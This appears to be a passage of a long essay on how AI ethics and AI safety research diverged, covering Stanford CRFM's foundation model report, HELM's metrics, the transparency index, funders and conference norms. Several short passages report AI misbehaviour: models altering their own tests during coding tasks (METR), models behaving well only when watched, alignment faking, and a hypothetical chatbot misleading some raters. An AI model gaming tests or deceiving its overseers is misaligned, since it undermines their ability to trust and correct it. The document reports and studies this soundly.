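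So far, the field has more questions than results in this area. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), about aligning AI together with institutions, cites the 2021 recommender paper, but a citation is weak evidence that the earlier paper's methods work elsewhere. The Prosocial Design Network's *Prosocial Design After Social Media* (2026) is about what researchers should do now that much conversation has moved to group chats and chatbots. It cites Meta's figures that only 7% of time on Instagram and 17% on Facebook goes to posts from friends or accounts people follow. Meta produced these figures to defend itself in an antitrust case, but if they are roughly right, the public arguments that most of these experiments tried to improve are a shrinking part of what people see.

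The most useful lesson for agents that carry out tasks may concern people who never use the system. Stray and colleagues mentioned navigation software that sends drivers through quiet neighbourhoods. Each driver gets the route they wanted, and a survey of drivers would not reveal the residents' complaint.

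## Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models

Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) studies large models that are trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. The same model may end up in a medical chatbot, a search engine and a hiring tool, so it is less clear what to test than with a system built for one purpose, such as a social media feed. Fairness researchers, safety researchers, lawyers and doctors all have reasons to study foundation models, and Stanford opened the centre in August 2021 partly to bring these groups together.

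Its director, the computer scientist Percy Liang, had already worked on problems from both fields. Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", was his doctoral student. In "Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization" (2018), Liang, Tatsunori Hashimoto and two co-authors studied how a product that works badly for a minority can get even worse for them. Some of those users give up on it, so the company collects less data from them and the next version serves them less well. To prevent this, the researchers trained the model for whichever users it served worst, without having to know their race or gender. The technique comes from robustness research, where engineers use it to prepare a model for unfamiliar data.

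### A report by more than 100 people

The centre introduced itself with *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a 212-page report with over 100 authors. Liang led the project with Rishi Bommasani, then his doctoral student. Small groups wrote the 26 sections, on subjects from robotics to copyright. Fairness, misuse and AI safety each have their own section.

Bommasani, Esin Durmus and three others wrote the fairness chapter. They distinguish a bias inside the model from the harm it does in a particular application. For example, a speech model might understand African American English poorly, but this harms people only when a company builds something on the model, such as software for job interviews or for transcribing court hearings. Those people may complain to the company, but it has no established way to pass the complaint to the model's developer.

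The misuse chapter is mostly about propaganda and harassment. A Russian influence operation aimed at Americans had a budget of $12.2 million in 2017, and a later one paid American freelancers $75 to $200 an article. The chapter predicts that language models will cut these costs, because a few editors could correct a model's drafts. It also refers readers to the fairness chapter, because software that detects harmful posts will wrongly flag some innocent ones, possibly more often for some groups.

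In the safety chapter, Alex Tamkin, Geoff Keeling and two others consider how a model trained only to imitate people might come to pursue goals. For instance, a robot that learns from videos might punch its operator if the videos include boxing. They also explain why it is hard to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. GPT-3 became much better at addition when people put commas in the numbers, so a model that fails a test may pass when the question is written differently.

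The fairness and safety chapters never refer to each other. The editors put safety in the part on technology and fairness in the part on society, which probably made cross-references less likely. But the two chapters share the argument that a flaw in one model can spread to everything built on it.

Suppose three employers use different software, and each program wrongly rejects one good applicant in ten. If the programs err independently, about one good applicant in 1,000 will be rejected by all three. If the employers share a model that always makes the same mistakes, that rises to one in ten. The safety chapter applies the same reasoning to critical infrastructure, where a system and its backup could fail together because they rely on the same model.

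In "Picking on the Same Person" (2022), Bommasani, Liang, the philosopher Kathleen Creel and two others tested the part of this argument about people. They found that systems trained on the same data tended to fail the same individuals. The results for systems built on the same foundation model were mixed and depended on how engineers had adapted the model. The report's central worry about shared models was therefore plausible but too general.

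The contributors worked across ethics and safety more than their chapters did. Tamkin also co-wrote the report's chapter on the ethics of scale, which discusses when researchers should refuse to build a model. He and Durmus later joined Deep Ganguli's team at Anthropic. Ganguli had also come from Stanford. Keeling later wrote about alignment with Iason Gabriel.

### The argument over "foundation"

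The name "foundation models" caused more argument than the report's contents. At the launch workshop, the Berkeley computer vision researcher Jitendra Malik called the models "castles in the air", as Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis recount in *Has AI found a new Foundation?* (2021). Malik argued that intelligence begins with perceiving and acting in a physical world, which a model trained on text has never done. Davis told Tech Monitor that the models were "not foundational for AI, or anything else". He and Marcus thought they could do almost anything well enough for a demonstration but very little reliably.

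AI ethics researchers worried instead that a new name could make their years of criticism of large language models seem out of date. The centre had invited Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, who had co-written the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, to speak at the workshop, but only Mitchell accepted. She also had doubts, including about what the centre might give up in return for access to companies' computing power.

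In *Reflections on Foundation Models*, Bommasani and Liang (2021) replied to the critics. They had held a tournament among candidate names, including "pretrained model", "base model" and "pluripotent model". They considered "language model" too narrow because similar models also handled images, proteins and speech. They chose "foundation" over "foundational" because a foundation is unfinished and can be shaky, whereas "foundational" would suggest that the models contain the basic principles of AI. They agreed that models should be grounded in the physical world, and pointed to models trained on images and video as a start. They argued that the new name made the older criticism more urgent, since a fault in a foundation affects everything built on it.

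Their reply deals well with the complaint that the name claims too much about AI as a whole, but it is less convincing about the impression the name gives. Most people expect a foundation to be solid, and Liang said, in remarks on the website of the data company Snorkel AI, that "language model" had "undersold the potential of these models". The name both warned about the models and promoted them. American lawmakers used it in the title of a transparency bill, while the European Union chose "general-purpose AI models" for its AI Act.

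### How HELM tests a model

By 2022 dozens of language models were available, but their developers had tested them on different things. The centre responded with HELM, which Liang, Bommasani, Tony Lee and many colleagues introduced in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022). They first listed what people might want from a language model, so that any gaps in their tests would be visible, and then chose tests to cover as much of the list as they could.

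Each test in HELM, called a scenario, combines a task, a domain and a language, such as answering questions about Wikipedia articles in English. The researchers tried to apply seven kinds of measurement to each of the 16 core scenarios, and measured 98 of the 112 possible pairs.

| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often the model is right |
| Calibration | Whether it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident |
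| Robustness | Accuracy when the input contains typing errors and similar changes |
| Fairness | Accuracy when the input has a different dialect, or different names and gendered words |
| Bias | Whether the output mentions some groups more than others, or links them with certain jobs |
| Toxicity | How often automatic software rates the output as offensive |
| Efficiency | The time and energy the model uses |

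To measure fairness, the researchers rewrite each question, for example in African American English or with names more common among Black Americans. The model gets credit for a question only if it answers every version correctly:

fairness = (1/N) × Σ min(s(x), s(x′), s(x″), …)

Here *N* is the number of questions, *s* is the score for an answer, *x* is the original question, and *x′* and *x″* are rewritten versions. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. In the other dialect, it gets five of those 80 wrong and three of the other 20 right. Its fairness score is 75%, because the three gains don't count.

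HELM uses the same formula for robustness, with typing errors in place of dialects and names. Safety researchers have long wanted models to cope with unfamiliar inputs, and fairness researchers have wanted them to serve people who write differently. HELM treats these as the same kind of failure, and is one of the neater technical links between the fields. But swapping a name or rewriting a sentence by rule is a crude way to represent a person's race, for the reasons Kasirzadeh and Smart gave in their paper on Nora's mortgage.

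The researchers also compared real groups where the data allowed it. All the models were worse at predicting tweets in African American English than tweets in white American English. Prediction was measured in bits per byte, where lower is better. Meta's OPT, the best model at this task, scored 2.114 on the African American English tweets and 1.506 on the white American English tweets.

The bias score is based on counts of male and female words. If a model's output contains 70 male words, such as "he" and "father", and 30 female ones, the score is half the total distance from an even split: ½ × (|0.7 − 0.5| + |0.3 − 0.5|) = 0.2. The researchers make a similar calculation for words that appear near the name of an occupation. The method takes little effort and anyone can repeat it, but it doesn't distinguish praise from insults. It also uses an even split as the standard for unbiased text,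 so an accurate summary of an article about a convent would count as biased because it would mention mostly women.

### The same test for everyone

The researchers tested 30 models from 12 organisations. They gave each model the same five solved examples before each question, then repeated the test with other sets of examples to check how much the choice of examples affected the results. Before HELM, developers had tested the average model on 17.9% of the core scenarios, and some well-known models had no scenario in common. HELM raised the figure to 96%.

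Standardised testing helped people choose or criticise models, because companies had been free to report the tests that suited them. But identical instructions can suit some models better than others. OPT scored 79.1% on a common-sense test when each possible answer was presented separately, and 30.2% when all the answers appeared together as a multiple-choice question. Random guessing would have scored about 25%.

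Ganguli and three colleagues at Anthropic made a similar complaint in "Challenges in Evaluating AI Systems" (2023). They welcomed HELM as an outside check but said it did not use the conversational format their models expected, which could make its results misleading. They also found it slow to add new models. But if the centre had given each developer its preferred format, it would have returned some control over the test to the companies.

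### A win rate worked through

The centre used the mean win rate to turn dozens of results into a ranking. This is the share of the other models that a model beats in each scenario, averaged over all scenarios. The scores below are invented.

| Model | Medical questions | School mathematics | Average score | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71% | 52% | 61.5% | 0.75 |
| B | 70% | 90% | 80% | 0.75 |
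| C | 69% | 50% | 59.5% | 0 |

On the medical questions, A beats both of the others and gets 1, B beats one and gets 0.5, and C gets 0. In mathematics, B gets 1, A gets 0.5 and C gets 0. A and B therefore tie, although A leads by only one point in medicine and B leads by 38 in mathematics. The win rate also makes C look much worse than A, when it is almost as good in both subjects.

The ranking also depends on which other models are included. If a fourth model scores 70.5% in medicine and 40% in mathematics, A's mean win rate rises to 0.83 and B's falls to 0.67, so A now leads even though neither model's answers have changed.

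HELM reported individual scores and a separate win rate for each metric, but many readers wanted to know only which model came top, and most looked at the accuracy ranking. A model could lead that ranking while treating dialects badly. In HELM Capabilities, a later version with harder questions, the centre switched from win rates to average scores.

### From one benchmark to several

HELM's breadth made it expensive to run, and in late 2023 the centre released a cheaper version, HELM Lite. Its ten scenarios cover general knowledge, science, medicine, law, stories, translation and mathematics. None covers bias or toxicity, so the version that was easiest to use left out much of what had interested AI ethics researchers in HELM.

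Public tests are also easy to cheat on. In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025), researchers trained small, outdated models on HELM Lite's test questions. The models reached the top of the rankings but were of little practical use. This can be a problem even when a company doesn't mean to cheat, because published questions can end up in training data by accident.

The centre then built separate safety tests. HELM Safety, from November 2024, combines five existing question sets and covers violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception.

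| Collection | What it contains |
|---|---|
| BBQ | The stereotype questions that Anthropic's team also used, including the one about the Uber |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 plainly harmful requests |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests, some of them disguised to get past a model's restrictions |
| Anthropic's red-teaming data | Messages that paid workers wrote to provoke a chatbot |
| XSTest | Harmless requests that sound harmful, such as how to "kill" a computer process, mixed with unsafe ones |

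Researchers from both fields wrote these collections, and a developer can now see a model's results on them side by side. XSTest is included because a model could otherwise score well by refusing everything. Ganguli and his colleagues had run into this problem with BBQ, where some of their models got a perfect bias score of zero. The team was pleased until someone read the outputs and found that the models weren't answering the questions.

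AIR-Bench 2024, which Liang helped to write, defines risks as what company policies or government rules prohibit. Yi Zeng and colleagues collected 16 company policies and eight sets of government rules from the European Union, the United States and China. They sorted the prohibitions into 314 categories and wrote 5,694 prompts to test them. The categories fall under four headings: system and operational risks, content safety, societal risks, and legal and rights-related risks. They include both cyberattacks and discrimination.

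Basing AIR-Bench on existing rules avoids an argument about whether bias belongs to "safety", and lets a regulator trace each question to a rule. It also leaves the governments and companies that wrote the rules to decide what counts as a risk. A government may ban speech it finds inconvenient, and a company has no reason to forbid a harm that is part of its business. AIR-Bench mostly rewards refusals, so a high score shows that a model refuses requests that a government or company has prohibited.

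### What the tests leave out

HELM Safety treats deception as the risk that a person will use a model to deceive someone. Safety researchers also worry that a model will deceive its own developer, for example by behaving well only when its input looks like a test. Grading a model's replies to a few thousand short questions won't establish whether it does this.

HELM also lacks long tasks. METR caught models altering their own tests during programming tasks in which they could edit files and run code. A model that only answers questions has no chance to do this. Nearly all of HELM belongs to the capability layer in Laura Weidinger's scheme from DeepMind, and we can learn little from it about what happens to people who use a model for months.

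These gaps matter more in 2026 than they did in 2022, because companies now sell models as agents that work for hours with little supervision. Most of the original scenarios are also too easy to show differences between the leading models. HELM remains useful as a record of how older models compared and as a method others can apply to harder questions, but a good score on it is weak evidence that a current agent is safe.

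### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Testing a model cannot reveal some of the most important facts about it, such as where its training data came from or what its developer paid data labellers. To assess whether developers disclose such facts, the centre and researchers at other universities created *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023). It has 100 indicators, each worth one point, which cover the resources used to build a model, the model itself, and its distribution and use. One indicator is whether the developer discloses the wages it pays for data labour, and others concern copyrighted data, the model's risks and its effects on users.

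For the first edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the team searched for public information about ten companies, scored them and let them contest the results. In 2024 it instead asked 19 companies to submit reports, and 14 did, according to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024).

| Edition | Companies scored | Average score out of 100 | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
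| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | The team's own search |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | Reports from all 14 companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | Reports from seven companies, and from the team for the other six |

The 21-point rise in 2024 was partly genuine, as each company disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. But the 2024 average leaves out the five companies that did not submit reports, and they may well have been more secretive than the rest. Even the participants averaged only 46% on the indicators for data, labour and computing power, compared with 65% on those for distribution and use.

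The fall in scores in 2025 is also hard to interpret. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team had replaced some indicators and made others stricter, so a company that disclosed exactly the same things in both years could have lost points. The team had also added companies such as xAI, Midjourney and DeepSeek for the first time. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) nevertheless presents the fall as a loss of openness across the industry.

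The companies' own behaviour is clearer evidence of a decline. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) names the seven companies that submitted reports, including Google, OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and Mistral had submitted reports in 2024, but this time the CRFM team had to write theirs. IBM's top score of 95 points shows that a high score is possible, though IBM sells mainly to businesses that want such paperwork.

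The index measures disclosure, so a company earns the same point whether it reports paying its data workers badly or well. It also weights its indicators equally, so a missing wage figure counts as much as a missing test for dangerous abilities. Researchers in both fields can find what they need in the individual indicators, but the total is a rough guide to how responsibly a company behaves.

### Who used the work

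The transparency index probably had the most influence, mainly on policy. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) credits the first edition with contributing to the EU AI Act's disclosure rules and to the American transparency bill. It credits the second with prompting companies to set up internal disclosure procedures. These are the index team's own claims, and lawmakers had other reasons to want more openness, but the companies' reports are public. Much of what the index rewards is documentation that AI ethics researchers, including Gebru and Mitchell, had been requesting since before 2020.

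Safety researchers have taken less from the centre. Anthropic's staff engaged seriously with HELM, but they and other safety researchers mostly built their own tests for the dangers that concerned them most. The centre took more from safety researchers than they took from it, since HELM Safety relies on Anthropic's red-teaming data. AI companies of every kind also used HELM to compare their models' abilities, which had little to do with either ethics or safety.

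Liang has increasingly worked on building and running open models. He co-founded Together AI, a company that runs openly available models for its customers, and in 2025 he helped start Marin, a project whose members develop models in public and publish failed experiments as well as successful ones. This work responds to a complaint in the 2021 report that universities could study companies' models but not change how anyone built them.

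Bommasani moved into policy and now has strong connections in both AI ethics and AI safety. He contributed to the first international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, was a vice-chair of the group that drafted the transparency rules in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and was a lead author of California's 2025 report on frontier AI policy. He also co-wrote "Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems" with Weidinger, Mitchell, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Ganguli. The paper's contributors came from most of the organisations in this history.

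In November 2026 he started a non-profit, STABL, with Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan. Narayanan had co-written a textbook on fairness with Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas, the organisers of the first FAT/ML workshop. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that alignment is only one of many defences against AI's risks, and that the most neglected is society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They also plan to test AI on the kind of long, open-ended work that HELM left out. In their first trial, agents wrote research papers, which expert reviewers rejected.

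## How funders sorted researchers

University researchers rely on grants to pay students and buy computing power, so they have good reason to study what funders want studied. Since 2015, AI safety and AI ethics have mostly had different funders. The main safety funders want to prevent catastrophe, while the foundations that support AI ethics want to protect people's rights and give them a say in how AI is used. Funders' published rules make it fairly clear what each would pay for, but it is much harder to show that the money changed what anyone studied.

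### The first safety grants

After the San Juan meeting in January 2015, Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. According to the institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), any project that made AI more robust or beneficial was eligible, but priority went to work that would still matter if AI greatly surpassed its abilities at the time. The institute expected to spend about half the money on computer science and the rest on policy, education, law, ethics and economics. Its sample topics included privacy, autonomous weapons and job losses, but not discrimination.

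Applicants first sent a short summary. A panel invited the best applicants to write full proposals, which outside experts then reviewed. Applicants did not need earlier publications on the subject, because the institute wanted to attract newcomers. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) announced that 37 teams, chosen from nearly 300 applicants, would share about $7 million.

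Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, supplied $1,186,000 of this. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains that the panel would otherwise have had to reject some of the strongest proposals. Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy, joined the panel. He argued for 11 proposals at the first stage; ten advanced and four won grants. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) says staff thought these would probably have failed without him.

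In the same review, the staff judged that nine promising projects would probably not have happened without the competition. Eight other grants went to people or organisations in effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good per unit of effort, and the staff thought these recipients might well have done similar work anyway. The staff had also become more worried about researchers who described their existing work as AI safety and carried on as before. Many of the projects had only about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy expected one graduate student to cost, and on that budget it is easier to relabel existing research than to start something new.

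### Five years at a time in Berkeley

In August 2016 Open Philanthropy committed much more, $5,555,550 over five years, to launch Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI. Open Philanthropy hoped the centre would make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and perhaps build careers in it. It also wanted a major university to help establish the subject as a normal part of machine learning.

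Open Philanthropy was thus openly trying to influence what people studied, but it had chosen Russell because he was already more focused on the dangers of advanced AI than any comparably senior academic it knew. He also had about $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, which funded Cambridge's centre, though Open Philanthropy understood that he would not announce a new centre without substantially more money. According to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*, Open Philanthropy renewed the grant in January 2021 for another five years. The renewal provided $11,955,246 for research and student training related to the risks of advanced AI.

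By 2025 Open Philanthropy was giving applicants detailed guidance on topics. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered about $40 million for technical safety research and listed 21 areas. Stars marked the favoured areas, such as experiments on models that pretend to share their trainers' goals, and daggers marked areas where proposals would have to meet a higher standard. Applicants first submitted a 300-word outline. Staff could then ask them to connect their proposals to two scenarios, one about AI agents of near-human ability that develop their own goals and the other about superintelligence.

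One of the 21 areas was models that trick their human raters. A fairness researcher could have applied to study whether a chatbot misleads some groups of raters more than others. But she might have had to explain how this would help keep a superintelligent machine under control, and she could reasonably have changed the experiment to make that easier to explain.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to technical safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to exceed $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The total includes $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote DeepMind's list of harms from language models.

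Safety researchers have also lost a large funder. The cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried opened the FTX Future Fund in February 2022, and it collapsed with his exchange that November.

### Foundations, Amazon and community groups

In 2017, the Knight Foundation, Omidyar Network and others started the $27 million Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, a dedicated fund for AI ethics and an early sponsor of the FAT* conference.

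Public money followed in 2019. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), a government agency that funds basic research, and Amazon each committed up to $10 million over three years to research on fairness in AI, according to ASME's *National Science Foundation and Amazon Team up to Pursue Fairness*. Amazon had no part in choosing the projects. AIwire (2019) reported that this did little to reassure sceptics, who feared that large technology companies were gaining too much influence over the rules for their own products. Amazon Science's *U.S. National Science Foundation, in collaboration with Amazon* lists 13 projects from the 2022 round, including work on bias and more accessible speech recognition.

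The largest commitment came in October 2025. Ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Omidyar and Mozilla, promised $500 million over five years to a coalition called Humanity AI, the MacArthur Foundation announced. They wanted ordinary people to have a stake in the future of AI. The first pooled grants, in May 2026, gave $8 million to 12 organisations working on subjects such as democracy, workers' rights and journalism, according to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*.

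| Programme | Main field | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2015 | Safety | About $7 million |
| Open Philanthropy to Berkeley, 2016 and 2021 | Safety | $17.5 million over ten years |
| Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, 2017 | Ethics | $27 million |
| NSF and Amazon, from 2019 | Ethics | Up to $20 million over three years |
| NSF and Open Philanthropy, 2023 | Safety | $20 million planned over two years |
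| Humanity AI, 2025 | Ethics | $500 million over five years |
| Coefficient Giving, 2026 | Safety | Over $1 billion expected in one year |

NSF planned to spend about the same on each field, so the imbalance comes from private donors. Coefficient Giving alone expected to commit about ten times as much in 2026 as Humanity AI's yearly average. The comparison is rough because both totals include a lot besides research.

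Two calls that opened a day apart in September 2026 show how much the donors' aims differ. On 9 September Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind, for people who want to found safety organisations. The programme automatically rejects ideas unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). The next day Humanity AI offered $10 million for projects in education, work and the arts. Its *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) requires that the people most affected by AI define the goals and lead the work.

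A computer scientist who studies fairness may not suit either funding call. NSF has archived its fairness programme, and much of the new ethics money is for community groups. She therefore has a financial reason to move towards safety, whatever her own interests.

### Two calls from the same agency

NSF wrote a call on fairness in 2021 and a separate one on safety, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, in 2023. Because both came from the same funder, comparing them avoids most of the differences between funders.

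| | Fairness, 2021 | Safety, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Partner | Amazon | Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation |
| Largest grant | $1 million over three years | $1.5 million over four years |
| Lead researcher | Must have expertise in computer science | Any discipline |
| Main requirement | Fairness must drive the project, which must also show "computational innovation" | The team must state precisely what makes the whole system safe, and test it rigorously |
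| Excluded or sent elsewhere | Work centred on one privacy technique | Defence against attackers, and work that improves safety only by raising ordinary accuracy |
| Partner's employees | Could take part through a main job elsewhere | Could not take part at all |

Some technical work would have suited both NSF's fairness programme and its safety programme. For fairness, NSF wanted algorithms that adjust when the training and test data come from different groups of people. For safety, it wanted systems that cope with unfamiliar conditions, and it named criminal justice as one possible use. Percy Liang's method of training a model for whichever users it serves worst could have been the basis of a proposal to either.

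A sociologist and a computer scientist might want to study a hospital's risk score by asking patients and staff what it should predict, then finding out whether patients' objections can get the software changed or switched off. Under the fairness call, only the computer scientist could lead the project. NSF welcomed participatory design, but the pair would also have to invent something computational. Under the safety call, they would have to define safety before they started, even though they wanted patients to help define it.

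NSF's reviewers might have been more flexible than its rules. The fairness and safety calls were also never open at the same time, since the fairness deadline was in August 2021 and the first safety deadline was in May 2023.

### Why funders specialised

The Future of Life Institute wanted to fund research that was too speculative or long-term for anyone else to support. It therefore expected good candidates for its grants to generally be poor ones for the NSF, and vice versa. This argument was strong in 2015, when no similar grant competition existed. It is weaker now that AI safety has a billion-dollar funder, and research between AI ethics and AI safety may be more neglected.

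Coefficient Giving argues that transformative AI could arrive within a few years and that the world is unprepared. It turns down even good proposals to concentrate on what it considers most important, and it is short of staff to assess grants. In 2025 Open Philanthropy admitted that its 21 areas favoured subjects its evaluators already knew. A proposal that combines machine learning with sociology needs reviewers who can judge both, and a funder that has hired experts in only one will find it risky.

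Humanity AI starts from public anxiety about who controls the technology. Its director, Beth Goldberg, argues that people should design technology together in the schools, workplaces and cultural institutions where they use it (Humanity AI, 2026). On this view, letting technical experts choose the topics would defeat the purpose of designing it together.

### Grants that reached both fields

Berkeley's centre is the best evidence against a strict division between ethics and safety. Open Philanthropy paid for research on advanced AI, but the centre also funded Smitha Milli's study of anger in Twitter feeds and ran a contest to make social media less hostile. The centre had several funders, so it is unclear whose money went to which study. A five-year grant to a whole centre gives its researchers more freedom to pursue a problem than a grant for a single project.

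The Future of Life Institute's first round of grants was also broader than the institute's name suggests. At Stanford, it supported Stefano Ermon's work on how AI agents handle uncertainty and Michael Webb's study of how to keep AI's economic effects beneficial. Neither project was about fairness between groups, though Webb's dealt partly with workers.

At least one project in NSF's safety programme explicitly combined ethics and safety. Researchers at UCLA and the University of Illinois proposed to check what AI systems generate, hoping both to prevent discrimination and to align AI with human values. Their project was one of 11 awards, worth $10.9 million in total, that NSF listed. Open Philanthropy, a safety funder, had given the programme $5 million, so it probably helped to pay for work on bias.

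In 2026 Coefficient Giving also offered $10–30 million for work on how AI will affect health and wellbeing, particularly in poorer countries, according to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026). It kept this separate from its safety grants, so the same donors can support both subjects without bringing the researchers together. Grant labels can also mislead. Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly supports work on existential risk, recommended about $8 million in a "Fairness" track in 2026, but that money did not necessarily go to research on biased algorithms.

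### Government, company money and the turn to security

In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Researchers who wanted to study discrimination as a safety problem could no longer expect much interest there. According to Manifund, the backers of the institute's Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million, include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division. Their individual contributions are not public, so outsiders can't tell how far the companies are paying for research on their own products.

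The American government's priorities moved in a similar direction. NSF had excluded defence against attackers from its 2023 safety call, perhaps because it already had a cybersecurity programme. In 2026 NSF, the military research agency DARPA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation planned a joint university programme covering interpretability, control and resistance to attack. Granted AI, a site for grant applicants, reported awards of $750,000 to $3 million for projects of up to a year. A team can attack and repair a model in that time, but would struggle to track its effects on users.

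The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, funds both kinds of work through separate programmes. In October 2026 it gave 163 American community groups $50 million to spend as they choose, according to its *Supporting Communities* (2026). Manifund expects it to give about $250 million for AI safety in 2026, but researchers cannot apply for that money.

Safety researchers may soon depend even more on the industry's wealth. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) links the next wave of donations to two AI companies' stock market listings. Some funders are trying to stay independent of the industry. The Astralis Foundation, for example, refuses money from major AI companies and their employees.

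### Did the money change anyone's research?

Funders' aims, budgets and exclusions are on record, but the claim that these discouraged people from working across the fields is an inference, though a reasonable one. Grant announcements name only the winners, so there is no public record of cross-field proposals that were rejected or never written. Researchers may also have applied to safety funders because they already cared about safety, as Russell did.

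The most informative comparison would be between applicants who narrowly won a grant and those who narrowly missed one. In the 2015 competition, about eight of the 37 winning projects were below the cut-off until Open Philanthropy added money. Someone could compare what those teams and the teams ranked just behind them published before and after 2015. If both groups moved towards safety to the same extent, the grants were probably not the cause. Eight teams are too few for a firm answer, but NSF and Coefficient Giving have records of many more applicants.

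Even a large comparison of this kind would miss the influence of the call for proposals itself, because rejected applicants had also shaped their ideas to suit the funder. Measuring that influence would require following similar researchers who never applied. Either study would need the funders' cooperation, since they generally keep rejected proposals confidential.

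## How conferences, hiring and reputation sorted researchers

A researcher who wins a grant still has to publish the results, find the next job and keep the respect of colleagues. All three depend on how other researchers judge the work, and people in AI ethics and AI safety often apply different standards. Their judgements can push someone towards one field even if nobody objects to working in both.

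### What each venue rewards

FAccT is formally open to safety research, and listed "Sociotechnical approaches to AI safety" and "Value alignment and human feedback" among its topics for the 2027 conference. But for both 2026 and 2027, the organisers ruled out work that lacks deep engagement with the social side of computing or is "focused on purely hypothetical concerns". A study of how a chatbot misleads its users would qualify, but a proof about whether a future machine would let its owner switch it off probably wouldn't, and neither would a purely mathematical paper on fairness.

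FAccT (2026) tells reviewers in its guide not to mark a paper down for using simple methods or older models, which helps researchers who can't afford the newest ones. The AIES call for papers, *9th AAAI Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* (2026), particularly encourages work on real deployments and institutions, though its topics include the control and oversight of AI systems as well as fairness.

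Machine learning conferences put more weight on what other engineers can use. NeurIPS asks reviewers to judge a paper's quality, clarity, significance and originality. A paper that makes an existing method fairer can count as original, so the rules do not exclude fairness research. But authors who study a particular use of AI have to write for machine learning readers and offer insights that guide the development of methods. That last condition would be hard to meet with a careful account of what happened to one group of users.

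Many safety researchers skip conferences and instead put their papers on a preprint server and discuss them on LessWrong or its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety non-profit Apollo Research, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compares to three years in other fields. Safety researchers outside universities gave other reasons to David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and were too busy. The first reason suggests that some researchers had stopped looking for readers outside their own circle.

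The Alignment Forum's founders thought that immediate publication and readers' ratings would serve a young field better than journals. In 2021 the forum had 50 to 100 members, who could post without review. Working on alignment professionally was not enough to qualify for membership. According to the Alignment Forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, several existing members normally had to be excited about a newcomer's work. In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, a researcher who had co-written summaries of 70 papers on interpretable machine learning complains of being unable to answer comments on the summaries because the moderators had rejected the researcher's membership application.

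The forum also asked 34 early users what they wanted to read. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated new theoretical work on alignment 4.4 and new machine learning work on alignment 4.2, according to the Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!*. None of the survey's eight categories was about the effects of existing systems on society.

### One paper, two routes

A hypothetical doctoral student, Ana, studies a chatbot that helps tenants apply for housing benefit. She finds that it gives confident wrong answers more often to people who write hesitant English. Its developer trained it on human ratings, and Ana suspects that raters who wrote this way seldom caught its mistakes, so the training rewarded it for misleading them. She has interviewed 20 tenants and reproduced the effect in a small open model. Her research is about both discrimination and how training can teach a model to mislead the people who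 rate it.

On FAccT's 2026 timetable, Ana submits her paper on 13 January. She chooses a focus area, such as evaluations, which helps the organisers match her with an area chair and three reviewers. She receives the reviews on 20 February and has three days to reply. The reviewers want to know more about the tenants and whether they had any way to complain. Ana can keep a paragraph about more capable models that might fool every rater, but she can't build the paper around it.

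Ana will probably have to revise the paper before it is accepted. FAccT (2026) received 985 submissions and accepted 109 after the first round. It requested revisions to another 304 and accepted 216 of those. Ana has three and a half weeks to revise, learns on 15 April that the paper has been accepted, and presents it in June.

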